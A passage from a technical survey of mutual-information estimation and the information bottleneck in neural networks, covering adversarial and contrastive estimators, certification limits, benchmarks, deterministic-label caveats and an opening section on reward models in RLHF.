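Song and colleagues tested how much the adversary's training matters by giving it 1, 2, 5 or 10 steps per encoder step. They estimated I(A;T) with a kernel method that does not use the adversary. On the census data, where T had only ten dimensions, the estimate was 0.10 with one step and 0.06 with ten, against a limit of 0.10. On medical records, with 18 combinations of age and gender to hide, it rose from 0.17 to 0.28, still under the limit of 0.30. (The paper gives no units, but they are probably nats.) In these small representations, even a briefly trained adversary was enough to keep the information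 within the limit. Text encoders and face recognition vectors have many more dimensions, which leaves more ways to hide an attribute from the adversary.

### The Adversarial Information Bottleneck

In *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, Zhai and Zhang (2021) trained an encoder against an estimator network, as in MINE, to make image classifiers more resistant to adversarial examples. They thought random noise was why earlier bottleneck networks had shown disappointing resistance, so their encoder adds none.

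Training the statistics network to convergence after each change to the encoder would take too much computation, so it is trained for only a small number of steps and receives only the pixels with the largest influence on T. A subset of the pixels cannot share more information with T than the whole image does, so the result is a lower bound on a quantity that is itself a lower bound on I(X;T).

Leaving out the noise causes a more basic problem, because training can hardly change the exact I(X;T) of a deterministic encoder. The penalty can then do little except make it harder for a limited network to match activations to their images. This can still be useful. If all images of a digit have nearly the same activations, a small statistics network cannot tell which activation belongs to which image, and the classifier may respond less to small changes in the input. Zhai and Zhang found that the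 representations of each digit formed narrow, line-shaped clusters.

They reported improved resistance. This is the accuracy after the one-step attack, with each pixel changed by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 7.9% | 17.7% | 6.0% |
| Dropout | 36.1% | 43.0% | 14.5% |
| Variational bottleneck | 16.4% | 17.1% | 16.0% |
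| Nonlinear bottleneck | 45.1% | 21.8% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial bottleneck | 72.1% | 46.6% | 23.0% |

All five methods had similar accuracy on unaltered images of each dataset. The adversarial bottleneck's large advantage on MNIST shrank to half a percentage point over the nonlinear bottleneck on CIFAR-10, where dropout did better than the adversarial bottleneck on a weaker version of the attack (46.5% versus 41.8%). Zhai and Zhang also ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that produces an error. On all three datasets, it had to change images more for the adversarial bottleneck than for any other method. The changes were 2.20 versus 1.86 for dropout on MNIST, and 1.40 versus 1.13 for the nonlinear bottleneck on CIFAR-10.

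Zhai and Zhang attribute these results to compression. They plotted I(X;T) against I(T;Y) for different values of β. As β fell, both rose until the label information levelled off while the input information kept growing. On MNIST, resistance to attack peaked at the β where the curve bends. But they estimated the information with kernel density estimation, which adds noise only for the measurement, so their I(X;T) describes how tightly the activations cluster. The bend may help in choosing β, but it doesn't show that the network discarded information about its input.

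## How much information a sample can certify

The formula behind an adversarial estimate is a lower bound, but the estimate is computed from a finite set of examples. A second network can fit patterns that exist only in those examples, and the estimate may then exceed the true information. A reliable lower bound must leave a margin for this error, and the margin is so large that no practical dataset can certify more than a few dozen bits.

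### The limit of 2 ln N + 5

Call a lower bound certified if it comes from a procedure that takes N pairs (x, t) and returns a number that is, with probability at least 99%, no larger than the true mutual information. The procedure is distribution-free if this guarantee holds whatever distribution the pairs come from. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that for N of at least 50, any such procedure returns, with probability at least 96%, at most

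2 ln N + 5 nats

or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. For 60,000 samples, the size of the MNIST training set, this is 27 nats, or 39 bits, even if X and T share thousands of bits. Doubling the dataset adds only 2 bits, so certifying 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ pairs.

The limit matters for I(X;T), which can reach hundreds of bits in a wide layer with little noise, but not for the information T carries about the label, which is at most 3.3 bits for ten digits. It applies only to lower bounds, so it does not affect the variational penalty, which is an upper bound.

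### Why no procedure can do better

Mutual information I(X;T) cannot exceed the entropy H(X), so a certified lower bound on I(X;T) is also a certified lower bound on H(X). The same argument applies to continuous X after rounding, because fine enough rounding loses as little information as desired. The proof shows that a sample cannot certify a large entropy.

Suppose X is a uniform draw from 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes and T copies it, so they share 100 bits. A sample of 1,000 draws will almost certainly contain no repeats. With only 2²⁶ outcomes, about 67 million, X and T share 26 bits. The 1,000 draws form about half a million pairs, each with a 1 in 67 million chance of matching, so 99.3% of samples still contain no repeats. Entropy doesn't depend on the outcomes' names, so a procedure can only use how many outcomes occurred once, twice and so on. If it returned more than 26 bits for a sample without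 repeats, it would be wrong about the smaller distribution 99.3% of the time, and the guarantee allows 1%. It must therefore return at most 26 bits for any sample without repeats, which includes almost every sample from the larger distribution.

McAllester and Stratos extend this to any distribution by constructing a second one with fewer outcomes. They keep the kN² most common outcomes, where k is a constant that controls the risk of a repeat, and replace the rest with kN² equally likely outcomes of the same total probability. The new distribution has at most 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). The replaced outcomes are so rare, before and after the change, that N draws seldom include the same one twice, so samples from the two distributions usually have the same pattern of repeats. N is squared because the chance of a repeat depends on the number of pairs of draws.

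The argument applies only to procedures that must be right for every distribution, including the look-alike. A researcher who knows something about the distribution can do better. For instance, Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator for noisy networks relies on knowing the noise.

A sample of N can certify a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most ln N nats, or 15.9 bits from 60,000 samples, even if the procedure knows one of the two distributions exactly. MINE's formula shows why. Suppose every real pair scores 30 bits and all 60,000 shuffled pairs in the sample score 0, so the estimate is 30 bits. If one shuffled pair in 60,000 scores 30 in the whole distribution, the formula's true value is only 15.9 bits, and a sample of 60,000 misses that rare pair more than a third of the time. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that a number of samples that grows only polynomially is enough for MINE. McAllester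 and Stratos found an error in their proof, which applies an inequality for averages of bounded quantities to the exponentials of the scores without allowing for the exponentials' much larger range.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) extends the theorem to f-mutual information, a family of dependence measures that replace the logarithm in the definition with other convex functions. The limit becomes the largest value that M outcomes can produce. This is log M for ordinary mutual information. For total variation, which never exceeds 1, it is 1 − 1/M, so the limit hardly matters.

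### The contrastive bound stops at the batch size

The contrastive bound, also called InfoNCE, has a stricter ceiling. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and it turns the comparison of real and shuffled pairs into a multiple-choice test. For each input in a batch of K pairs, a network scores all K activations and has to pick the one that belongs to the input. If q is the probability it gives to the right activation,

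I(X;T) ≥ log₂ K − average of (−log₂ q), with q = 2^s(xᵢ,tᵢ) / Σⱼ 2^s(xᵢ,tⱼ)

In a batch of four photographs, if the right activation scores 3 and the other three score 0, q is 8/11, the loss is 0.46 bits and the bound is 2 − 0.46 = 1.54 bits. If the right one scores 10, the bound rises to 1.996 bits. Since the loss cannot be negative, the bound cannot exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however much information the activations carry. A batch of 128 has a ceiling of 7 bits, and reaching 39 bits would take a batch of about 550 billion. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives this ceiling as a reason why contrastive training can be sensitive to batch size.

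The bound is valid because adding independent inputs to X leaves the information about T unchanged. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, the 2019 comparison of bounds, gives the first proof that does not rely on an approximation. It also shows that the best scores do not depend on the batch size. A researcher can therefore train the scoring network on small batches, but still needs a large batch to measure a large amount of information.

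The ceiling also affects what a network learns. In *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied networks trained to maximise such bounds, for example between successive video frames. Recognising a few objects is enough to pick the right frame from a random batch, so training does little to make the network represent the rest. The researchers replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the data points are, and obtained more complete representations. In a bottleneck, the ceiling would instead let the network keep too much information. If T carries 100 bits and every activation in the batch is easy to match to its input, the estimate stays near 7 bits and its gradient is close to zero, so the penalty has almost no effect.

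When the designer has chosen the noise, the bounds need no learned scores. Averaging p(tᵢ|xⱼ) over all K inputs xⱼ in the batch gives an estimate of p(t) at each activation tᵢ. Using this estimate in the definition of mutual information gives a lower bound. Averaging over only the other K − 1 inputs, without the xᵢ that produced tᵢ, gives an upper bound. On average, the true value lies between the two. The gap is very wide when the batch is small and the activations are well separated, because the lower bound stays below log₂ K while the upper bound can become extremely large.

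### Bias against variance

The bounds without a batch ceiling are unstable. Suppose T identifies one of M equally common inputs, so the true information is log₂ M bits. The best possible score is log₂ M for matching pairs and minus infinity for all others. In the second term of MINE's formula, 2^s is M for one shuffled pair in M and 0 for the rest, so it has an average of 1 and a variance of M − 1. Reducing the standard deviation of a batch average to 0.1 takes about 100,000 shuffled pairs at 10 bits and 100 million at 20 bits. The batch therefore has to grow exponentially with the information, even when the scores are perfect.

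MINE subtracts the logarithm of a batch average. This logarithm is too low on average, which makes the estimate too high, so MINE's batch estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The related NWJ formula (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) avoids this bias by leaving out the logarithm, but its variance is still high. The contrastive bound has low variance, but once it reaches its ceiling, its bias grows by as much as the information does.

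*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* proposes a compromise. It mixes the batch average in the contrastive denominator with a learned approximation, giving the batch average a weight α between 0 and 1. The ceiling becomes log₂(K/α), so a batch of 64 with α = 0.01 can reach 12.6 bits instead of 6. The bounds were tested on pairs of correlated Gaussian vectors with 20 numbers each, and again after a random linear map and cubing had distorted one vector, which leaves the true information unchanged. These are the estimates with the best settings found for each bound, converted from nats to bits:

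| Bound | Gaussian, true value 2.9 | Gaussian, true value 8.7 | Gaussian, true value 14.4 | Distorted, true value 14.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.7 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| NWJ | 2.3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Interpolated | 2.7 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |

The interpolated bound came closest throughout, but it still fell 1.6 bits short of the largest value in the Gaussian case and 2.6 bits short in the distorted one. A version of NWJ that used the known distribution p(t|x), and so had to learn only the overall distribution of T, was accurate at every level. This version can also be used for networks with chosen noise, because p(t|x) is known if the noise has a usable formula.

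Later variants choose different points on the same trade-off. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a modified contrastive bound that, for very large batches, approaches a family of formulas ranging from NWJ's, the loosest, to MINE's, the tightest.

### Subtracting two entropies

McAllester and Stratos suggest an estimate that the theorem does not restrict. They write the information as a difference, I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), and estimate each entropy by fitting a model that predicts X, once without T and once with it. A model's cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, so a better model gives a closer estimate of each entropy.

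An upper bound on entropy is easy to certify because it is an average loss, and the average of bounded losses converges quickly. If no loss exceeds 1,000 bits, 60,000 samples fix the average to within about 7 bits at 99% confidence, even if the entropy is several hundred bits. A lower bound is harder to certify because it would have to rule out every better model. For example, a long string of pseudo-random digits looks unpredictable until someone discovers the short program that generated it. McAllester and Stratos remark that a lower bound on entropy amounts to a proof that no superintelligent predictor exists.

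What the method gives up is the direction of the error:

estimate = I(X;T) + excess loss of the model without T − excess loss of the model with T

If the true entropies are 100 and 60 bits and the models' cross-entropies are 104 and 61, the estimate is 43 bits instead of 40. If the second model's cross-entropy is too high by more than the first's, the estimate is too low. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and we can't tell from the cross-entropies whether it is too high or too low.

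In a test on Gaussian vectors of 128 numbers, each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on fresh batches of 128 pairs. The values are again in bits:

| Estimator | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| NWJ | 2.9 | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 6.0 | 26.6 | 150.3 |

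The test favours the difference method because simple models fit Gaussian data almost perfectly and even the logistic models have nearly the right shape. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every estimator towards the known answer, which a researcher with real data cannot do.

On text, they estimated 120 bits of shared information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. When the pairs were shuffled, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits instead of 0, an error of a few bits even in the easiest case. The models were trained on about 68,000 article pairs. No distribution-free procedure could certify more than about 39 bits from a sample of that size, so the 120-bit estimate is plausible but can't be proved from the data.

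### A benchmark without a winner

Estimators are easiest to judge on data whose true mutual information is known. When it is unknown, a researcher can only check consistency: independent variables should give 0, processing the data should never raise the estimate, and two independent copies of a pair should give twice the information of one. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) reports that none of the estimators it considered passed all three tests on images. The network in *MIST* (2025), which learns to estimate mutual information by supervised training, roughly passed the independence test and failed the other two.

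Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) built a wide set of tests with known mutual information in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. For the synthetic tests, they drew pairs of variables from distributions whose mutual information has an exact formula, then distorted each variable with an invertible map, which leaves the information unchanged. For the image tests, they drew a pair of related labels or brightness levels and replaced each with a random image that had that label or brightness. If each image fully reveals its label or brightness, the two images share exactly as much information as the original pair.

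They compared nearest-neighbour methods, variational methods such as MINE and the contrastive bound, and generative methods, which learn the distribution of the data, here with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. On the image tests, the errors in bits were:

| Estimator | Raw MNIST, same digit (true value 3.3) | Raw MNIST, brightness (true value 7.2) | CIFAR-10 as 16 features (true value 3.3) | CIFAR-10 as 512 features (true value 3.3) |
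|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Too slow | Too slow | Under 0.1 | Too slow |
| Contrastive | Too slow | Too slow | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| MINE | 0.6 | 3.3 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| NWJ | 2.0 | 5.0 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Diffusion | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | Unstable |

The variational methods failed completely on the raw CIFAR-10 images but gave near-perfect results after a separately trained image network had compressed them into features. The paired images share only their class, and the features presumably separate the classes already, so the estimator had little left to learn.

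On synthetic data with one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods beat the variational ones, especially at high information, and took far less computing. The diffusion estimator did best when the information was large. In 64 dimensions, with 100,000 samples and a true value of 185 bits, its estimate was about 144 bits for Gaussian data but only about 72 for uniformly distributed data with the same dependence. Its accuracy therefore depends on the distribution of each variable as well as the dependence between them. With few samples it tended to overestimate, and it was the least data-efficient of the three.

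Some errors do not depend on the number of samples. Two Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.999999 share 9.5 bits of information, and an error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, changes the result by roughly 0.7 bits. This sensitivity grows exponentially with the information. Foresti and colleagues point out that estimates in their low-dimensional tests stopped rising near this amount of information. They also criticise the simplest form of the entropy difference, because separately fitted models of X and of X given T may be inconsistent, which biases the result.

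### Accurate estimates when the dependence is simple

Mutual information between high-dimensional variables can be estimated from few samples if only a few hidden factors link the variables. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) tested this with ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers that shared 4 bits in total. Two random networks with fixed weights turned each side into 500 numbers, and the estimators received only these. With as few as 256 samples, about half the number of dimensions, the estimates came close to 4 bits.

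Their procedure has several safeguards. The scoring network maps each variable to a short vector, and the procedure lengthens this vector until the estimate stops rising. Training continues until the estimate on held-out data peaks, and the procedure reports the training estimate at that point. It then repeats the measurement on random subsets of the data and extrapolates the trend to an infinite sample. If the trend is not a straight line, the procedure reports failure instead of an estimate.

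The estimates got worse when the same information was spread over more hidden factors. With 100 factors sharing 4 bits, they recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 factors they stayed far too low, because each factor carried only 0.008 bits, too little to detect. At 8 bits with ten factors, the contrastive bound levelled off near 7 bits, the maximum for its batch size of 128. A version of MINE that clips extreme scores gave estimates that were much too high, but it became accurate once a variational penalty limited how much detail the short vectors could hold.

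Abdelaleem and colleagues ran a test on real images by pairing MNIST digits of the same class, one rotated and scaled, the other covered with noise. They estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits of mutual information from 16,384 pairs; the true value was 3.3. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples when the estimator was trained from scratch, but settled quickly at about 3 bits when it used a fixed, pretrained image network.

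None of this conflicts with the theorem of McAllester and Stratos, which allows a certified bound of up to 23 bits from 256 samples, far more than 4 bits. The error bars also come from the spread between subsets and are valid only if the dependence is simple and the scoring network is good enough. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can still be wrong when the trend looks straight.

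The two studies agree that variational estimators work when something, such as a pretrained network, has already reduced the data to the few features that matter. They also agree that the contrastive bound saturates, that nearest-neighbour methods are good enough in low dimensions, and that no estimator is reliable everywhere. In both studies, the image tests involve at most about 7 bits, carried by a class or a brightness level. These tests are similar to measuring a layer's information about the label, but often unlike measuring its information about the image, because an early layer can preserve thousands of independent details.

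### How much of a layer's input a decoder can recover

The input recoverability that the opening section introduced, which Spiridonov and colleagues proposed in October 2026, avoids bits altogether. For a patch X of a layer's input and its reconstruction X̂, the score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error between X and X̂) / (variance of X)

Spiridonov and colleagues fit the decoder on patches from 40,000 images and score it on 8,000 others. The score is an average error on new data, so estimating it does not require a sample that grows exponentially with the information.

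If X is a single Gaussian number, an R² of 0.99 guarantees at least 3.3 bits of information. For other data, guaranteeing a number of bits from R² requires a lower bound on the entropy of X, which a sample cannot certify when the entropy is large.

Variance and information can also rank layers differently. Suppose the input has two independent coordinates, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. One layer passes on only the first and another only the second, each with noise proportional to the coordinate's scale. The two layers carry the same number of bits, but R² is at most 0.99 for the first layer and 0.01 for the second. Spiridonov and colleagues found such disagreements when they modelled the patches of four layers as Gaussian, which gives an exact formula for the information. In one layer, trained filters carried 206 bits and random filters 261. Trained filters also carried less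 information in two other layers, but in those two they gave better reconstructions at low noise. The two measures gave opposite rankings in 6 of the 16 comparisons of trained with random filters.

A second check used patches of nine black or white pixels, which have at most 512 possible patterns, so the information can again be computed exactly. The rank correlation between information and R² was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one. The hardest comparison was between encoders trained on a labelling task and random ones, where the best decoder identified the encoder with more information in 90% of cases and the linear decoder in only 68%.

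This weakness matters when asking what training does to a layer. In 10 of 13 networks, the trained layers were on average less recoverable than random layers of the same shape. But the average difference ranged from −0.10 to +0.04, and in four networks it was smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to separate from the effect of the choice of decoder. The number of directions in which the input patches vary, relative to the number of output channels, predicted R² better than whether the layer was trained.

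The score is relative to a layer's own input, not the original photograph. A late layer can therefore score close to 1 by preserving nearly everything it receives, even if earlier layers discarded most of the image.

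## When the label is fully determined by the input

Even with exact information values, varying β in the bottleneck objective would give almost no control over compression in most classification tasks. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, traced this to the fact that each input in most datasets has one label, so X determines Y. This holds even when a label is debatable, because a training set usually contains each image only once. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, notes that neither CIFAR nor ImageNet contains the same image with two different labels.

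Kolchinsky and colleagues draw three conclusions about such datasets:

- Varying β does not trace the trade-off curve between compression and prediction.
- Every point on that curve has a trivial solution.
- The layers of an accurate network cannot trade prediction against compression.

### The partly erased label

The trade-off curve gives the largest possible I(T;Y) for each limit on I(X;T). I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), and by the data processing inequality it cannot exceed I(X;T). When X determines Y, some representation T reaches the smaller of these two bounds at every point on the curve. The curve therefore rises with slope 1 until it reaches H(Y), then stays flat.

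With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. For each input, a fair coin toss decides whether T is the correct label or a blank. A blank leaves all 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the label and a visible label leaves none, so H(Y|T) and I(T;Y) are both 1.66 bits. The entropy of T is 2.66 bits, which is 1 bit for the coin toss plus 3.32 bits for the label half of the time. Given the input, only the coin toss is uncertain, so I(X;T) = 2.66 − 1 = 1.66 bits.

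No representation with 1.66 bits about the input can carry more than that about the label, so the half-erased label is optimal. But it is useless as a feature, because the network must already have solved the classification problem to produce it, and then erases the answer at random. A classifier that guesses whenever it receives a blank is right 55% of the time. Changing the probability of a blank gives all the other points on the rising part of the curve.

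Compression need not merge similar classes, such as border collies and golden retrievers in ImageNet, before it merges dogs with teapots. Some optimal representations may merge similar classes first, but each has the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as some partly erased label, so the objective scores both equally.

Replacing I(X;T) with the entropy H(T) rules out the partly erased label, because the randomness in the erasure adds entropy but no information. The new objective still doesn't favour grouping similar classes. If all classes are equally common, pairing border collies with teapots scores the same as pairing them with golden retrievers.

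Label smoothing also produces points on the curve. It trains the network to give a little probability to every class instead of all of it to the correct one. Kudo proves that if the network is flexible enough and no input has two labels, a class sampled from the trained network's output probabilities is an optimal T. With ten classes and 10% smoothing, this T carries 2.60 bits about the input and 2.60 bits about the label. Kudo calls label smoothing a pragmatic bottleneck because it is simple to implement and optimal under these two conditions, which most datasets and deep networks meet. Kudo does not claim that it performs better than other bottleneck methods, and notes that it affects resistance to attacks differently.

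Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, gives a general reason for the straight line. If a summary of the input contains everything relevant to the label, the best trade-off between compression and prediction is the same for the summary as for the whole input. An encoder that also passes on other details keeps exactly that much more information about the input without predicting the label any better. When each input has only one label, the label itself is such a summary. The problem then reduces to compressing the label while predicting it, so each bit of compression removes one bit of information about the label.

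### Why β acts as a switch

The objective from the opening section amounts to maximising I(T;Y) − βI(X;T). Because I(T;Y) is at most I(X;T), every representation satisfies

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) · I(T;Y) ≤ (1 − β) · H(Y)  for β between 0 and 1

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) ≤ (1 − β) · I(X;T) ≤ 0  for β above 1

For β strictly between 0 and 1, only a T that carries the full label and nothing else reaches the upper limit. For β above 1, only a T that carries no information reaches it. In the ten-class example, a label that is visible with probability α scores α(1 − β) · 3.32. At β = 0.9, the full label scores 0.33 and a label with α = 0.5 scores 0.17. At β = 0.1, the scores are 2.99 and 1.49. The full label scores higher in both cases, so changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 does not change which T is best. At β = 1, every point on the rising line scores zero, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

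This is a problem only for someone who wants intermediate levels of compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants all the label information and nothing else can use any β between 0 and 1.

### Squaring the penalty

To restore control, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the penalty:

maximise I(T;Y) − β · I(X;T)²

On the rising line, both quantities equal the same number of bits r, so the score is r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β). For β = 0.3 this is 1.67 bits, about half the label. The half-erased label then scores 0.83, the full label scores 0.01 and a constant T scores 0. For β below 0.15 the full label is the best choice, and above that the best r falls smoothly as β grows. Unlike in the ordinary objective, β depends on the unit of information, so 0.3 for bits corresponds to 0.43 for nats.

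The square works because each further bit costs more than the one before, while its benefit stays constant. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any penalty that rises ever more steeply with I(X;T) has the same effect. They also show how to aim for a chosen amount r*, with the penalty

β · exp(η · (I(X;T) − r*))

When η is large, the penalty is negligible below r* and very large just above it. At η = 200, changing β tenfold moves the optimum by about 0.01 bits. In experiments with this setting, networks trained at different β reached roughly the same amount of information, 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on a set of questions sorted by type.

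These penalties control how much information T carries, but they don't remove the trivial solutions, because they depend only on I(X;T) and I(T;Y). For example, the half-erased label is still optimal at β = 0.3. Finding useful features requires another criterion, such as how similar the merged classes are.

### Layers of an accurate network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that early layers keep more information about the label, while later layers lose some of it in exchange for more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that this cannot happen in a network that classifies every example correctly. The last hidden layer must then carry all the information about the label, H(Y). Earlier layers carry at least as much, and no layer can carry more, so all layers carry the same amount. Later layers can still carry less information about the input, I(X;T).

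A few errors change little. Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty of a predictor with a known error rate, gives

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

where e is the error rate, K is the number of classes and h(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. For ten classes and 1% errors, the layers can differ by at most 0.11 bits of label information. The 2017 charts do not contradict this, because that experiment used a rule with built-in noise, so the input did not fully determine the label.

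### Experiments on MNIST

To test their analysis, Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network whose bottleneck layer has two neurons with added Gaussian noise. They used the distance-based estimate of I(X;T) from the nonlinear information bottleneck, and for each β they kept the best of 20 runs. With the ordinary penalty, they found only three outcomes on the training images:

| β | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
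|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 11.5 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Above 0, up to about 0.45 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Above about 0.45 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The jump to zero came at 0.45 instead of 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical limits, such as errors in the estimate, the restricted form of T and training that does not find the best solution.

With the squared penalty, the networks reached points all along the curve. The activations formed ten clusters at β = 0.05 (one per digit), six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0. The networks could not produce the partly erased label, because they add the same Gaussian noise to every activation and cannot erase a label at random. The groupings were not meaningful. In one run at β = 0.5, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

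Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues ran similar MNIST experiments with several penalties. The information broadly followed their formula, but it changed in steps that matched the number of clusters. The steps probably occur because a network that can only merge whole classes can reach only a limited set of information levels, although they had no proof of this.

### How label noise softens the result

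Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that the problem approximately persists when the inputs almost determine the labels. With ten classes and one label in 2,000 breaking the rule, the best solution at β = 0.5 stays within 0.09 bits of the full label in both I(X;T) and I(T;Y). With one in 100, the theorem guarantees only that the difference is at most 1.3 bits.

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) lists the few cases that have an exact solution. If a random fifth of the labels are missing, the curve still rises in a straight line, but with slope 0.8. β therefore still acts as a switch, at 0.8 instead of 1.

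Wrong labels bend the curve. Suppose there are two equally common classes and noise flips a random 20% of the labels. The noisy label then shares only 0.28 bits with the true class. The exact formula for this case gives:

| β | Best I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.45 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.86 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |

Here β does control the trade-off. The curve always bends like this if every label is possible for every input. The value of β above which it is best to learn nothing drops from 1 to (1 − 2 · 0.2)² = 0.36. Formulas like this are rare, and Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing the curve in general is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every dataset unless P = NP.

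Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, found such a threshold in variational networks trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with 20% of the labels flipped. They put the weight on the prediction term, so their threshold of 3.25 corresponds to a β of 0.31. At a larger β, the networks did no better than guessing. With much noisier labels, the threshold on β can fall to about 0.002. Limited capacity has a similar effect, because inputs that a small network cannot separate act like noisy labels. A network with 128 neurons per layer needed a smaller β than one with 512 to learn anything.

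Even a noisy training set has only one label per image, so a network with enough capacity to memorise every wrong label faces the deterministic problem again. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, Wu and colleagues found a threshold of 0.954, close to the deterministic value of 1. Partial memorisation may explain this, or the noise may have left some classes almost clean.

As β falls from the threshold to zero, the change is partly sudden and partly gradual. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, trained variational networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and saw several jumps in accuracy separated by gradual stretches, one of them from about β = 0.83 to 0.62. Their theory links each jump to the network starting to distinguish another class. In a test with four MNIST digits, the networks learned the digits with the noisiest labels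 last.

Datasets with several labels per image are a clearer exception. For CIFAR-10H, many people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they sometimes disagreed. Kudo optimised the ordinary objective directly on these labels and found better trade-offs than label smoothing can reach, probably because uniform smoothing ignores which classes people confuse.

### Why variational training changes gradually

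On MNIST, each image has one label, so optimising the exact objective would have produced a representation containing the full label for every β between 0 and 1. The variational networks of Alemi and colleagues instead changed gradually as β rose. Their noise ellipses grew, and their test error fell and then rose.

The difference comes from the variational penalty, which lies above I(X;T) by an amount that depends on how T is arranged. Take two equally common classes and one neuron with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, which places each class at its own activation. Scaling the neuron to suit the standard normal reference gives the lowest penalty for each distance between the two activations. The best distances are:

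| β | Distance | Variational penalty | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2σ | 0.50 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 0.34 | 4σ | 1.16 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 0.04 | 6σ | 1.66 bits | 0.99 bits |

Increasing the separation from 2σ to 4σ adds 0.42 bits about the label and 0.66 bits of penalty. Increasing it to 6σ adds only 0.08 more bits about the label and another 0.50 bits of penalty. This rising penalty per bit has the same effect as the square in the squared penalty. If the exact I(X;T) replaced the bound, the best choice at every β below 1 would be to separate the classes as far as possible. In this example, the gradual response comes entirely from the error in the bound, not from a trade-off in the data.

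*Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) derives an approximate formula for the optimum of the variational loss as a function of β, and aims to cover many levels of compression in a single training run. But variational networks often collapse under strong compression. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli (2026) trained them at eight levels of compression on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their accuracy averaged 57.3%. A fixed, pretrained image network with a small compressor and decoder for each level averaged 65.6%. Most of that advantage came from the strongest compression, where the variational networks collapsed.

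## Information penalties in language and reward models

Language model developers use the variational bottleneck to stop a network from relying on features that happen to accompany good answers. The best-developed example is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer.

Reward models serve in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that turns its last activations into one number, r. The predicted probability that people prefer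 answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so a gap of 1 between the scores means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training raises the probability of the choices that people made.

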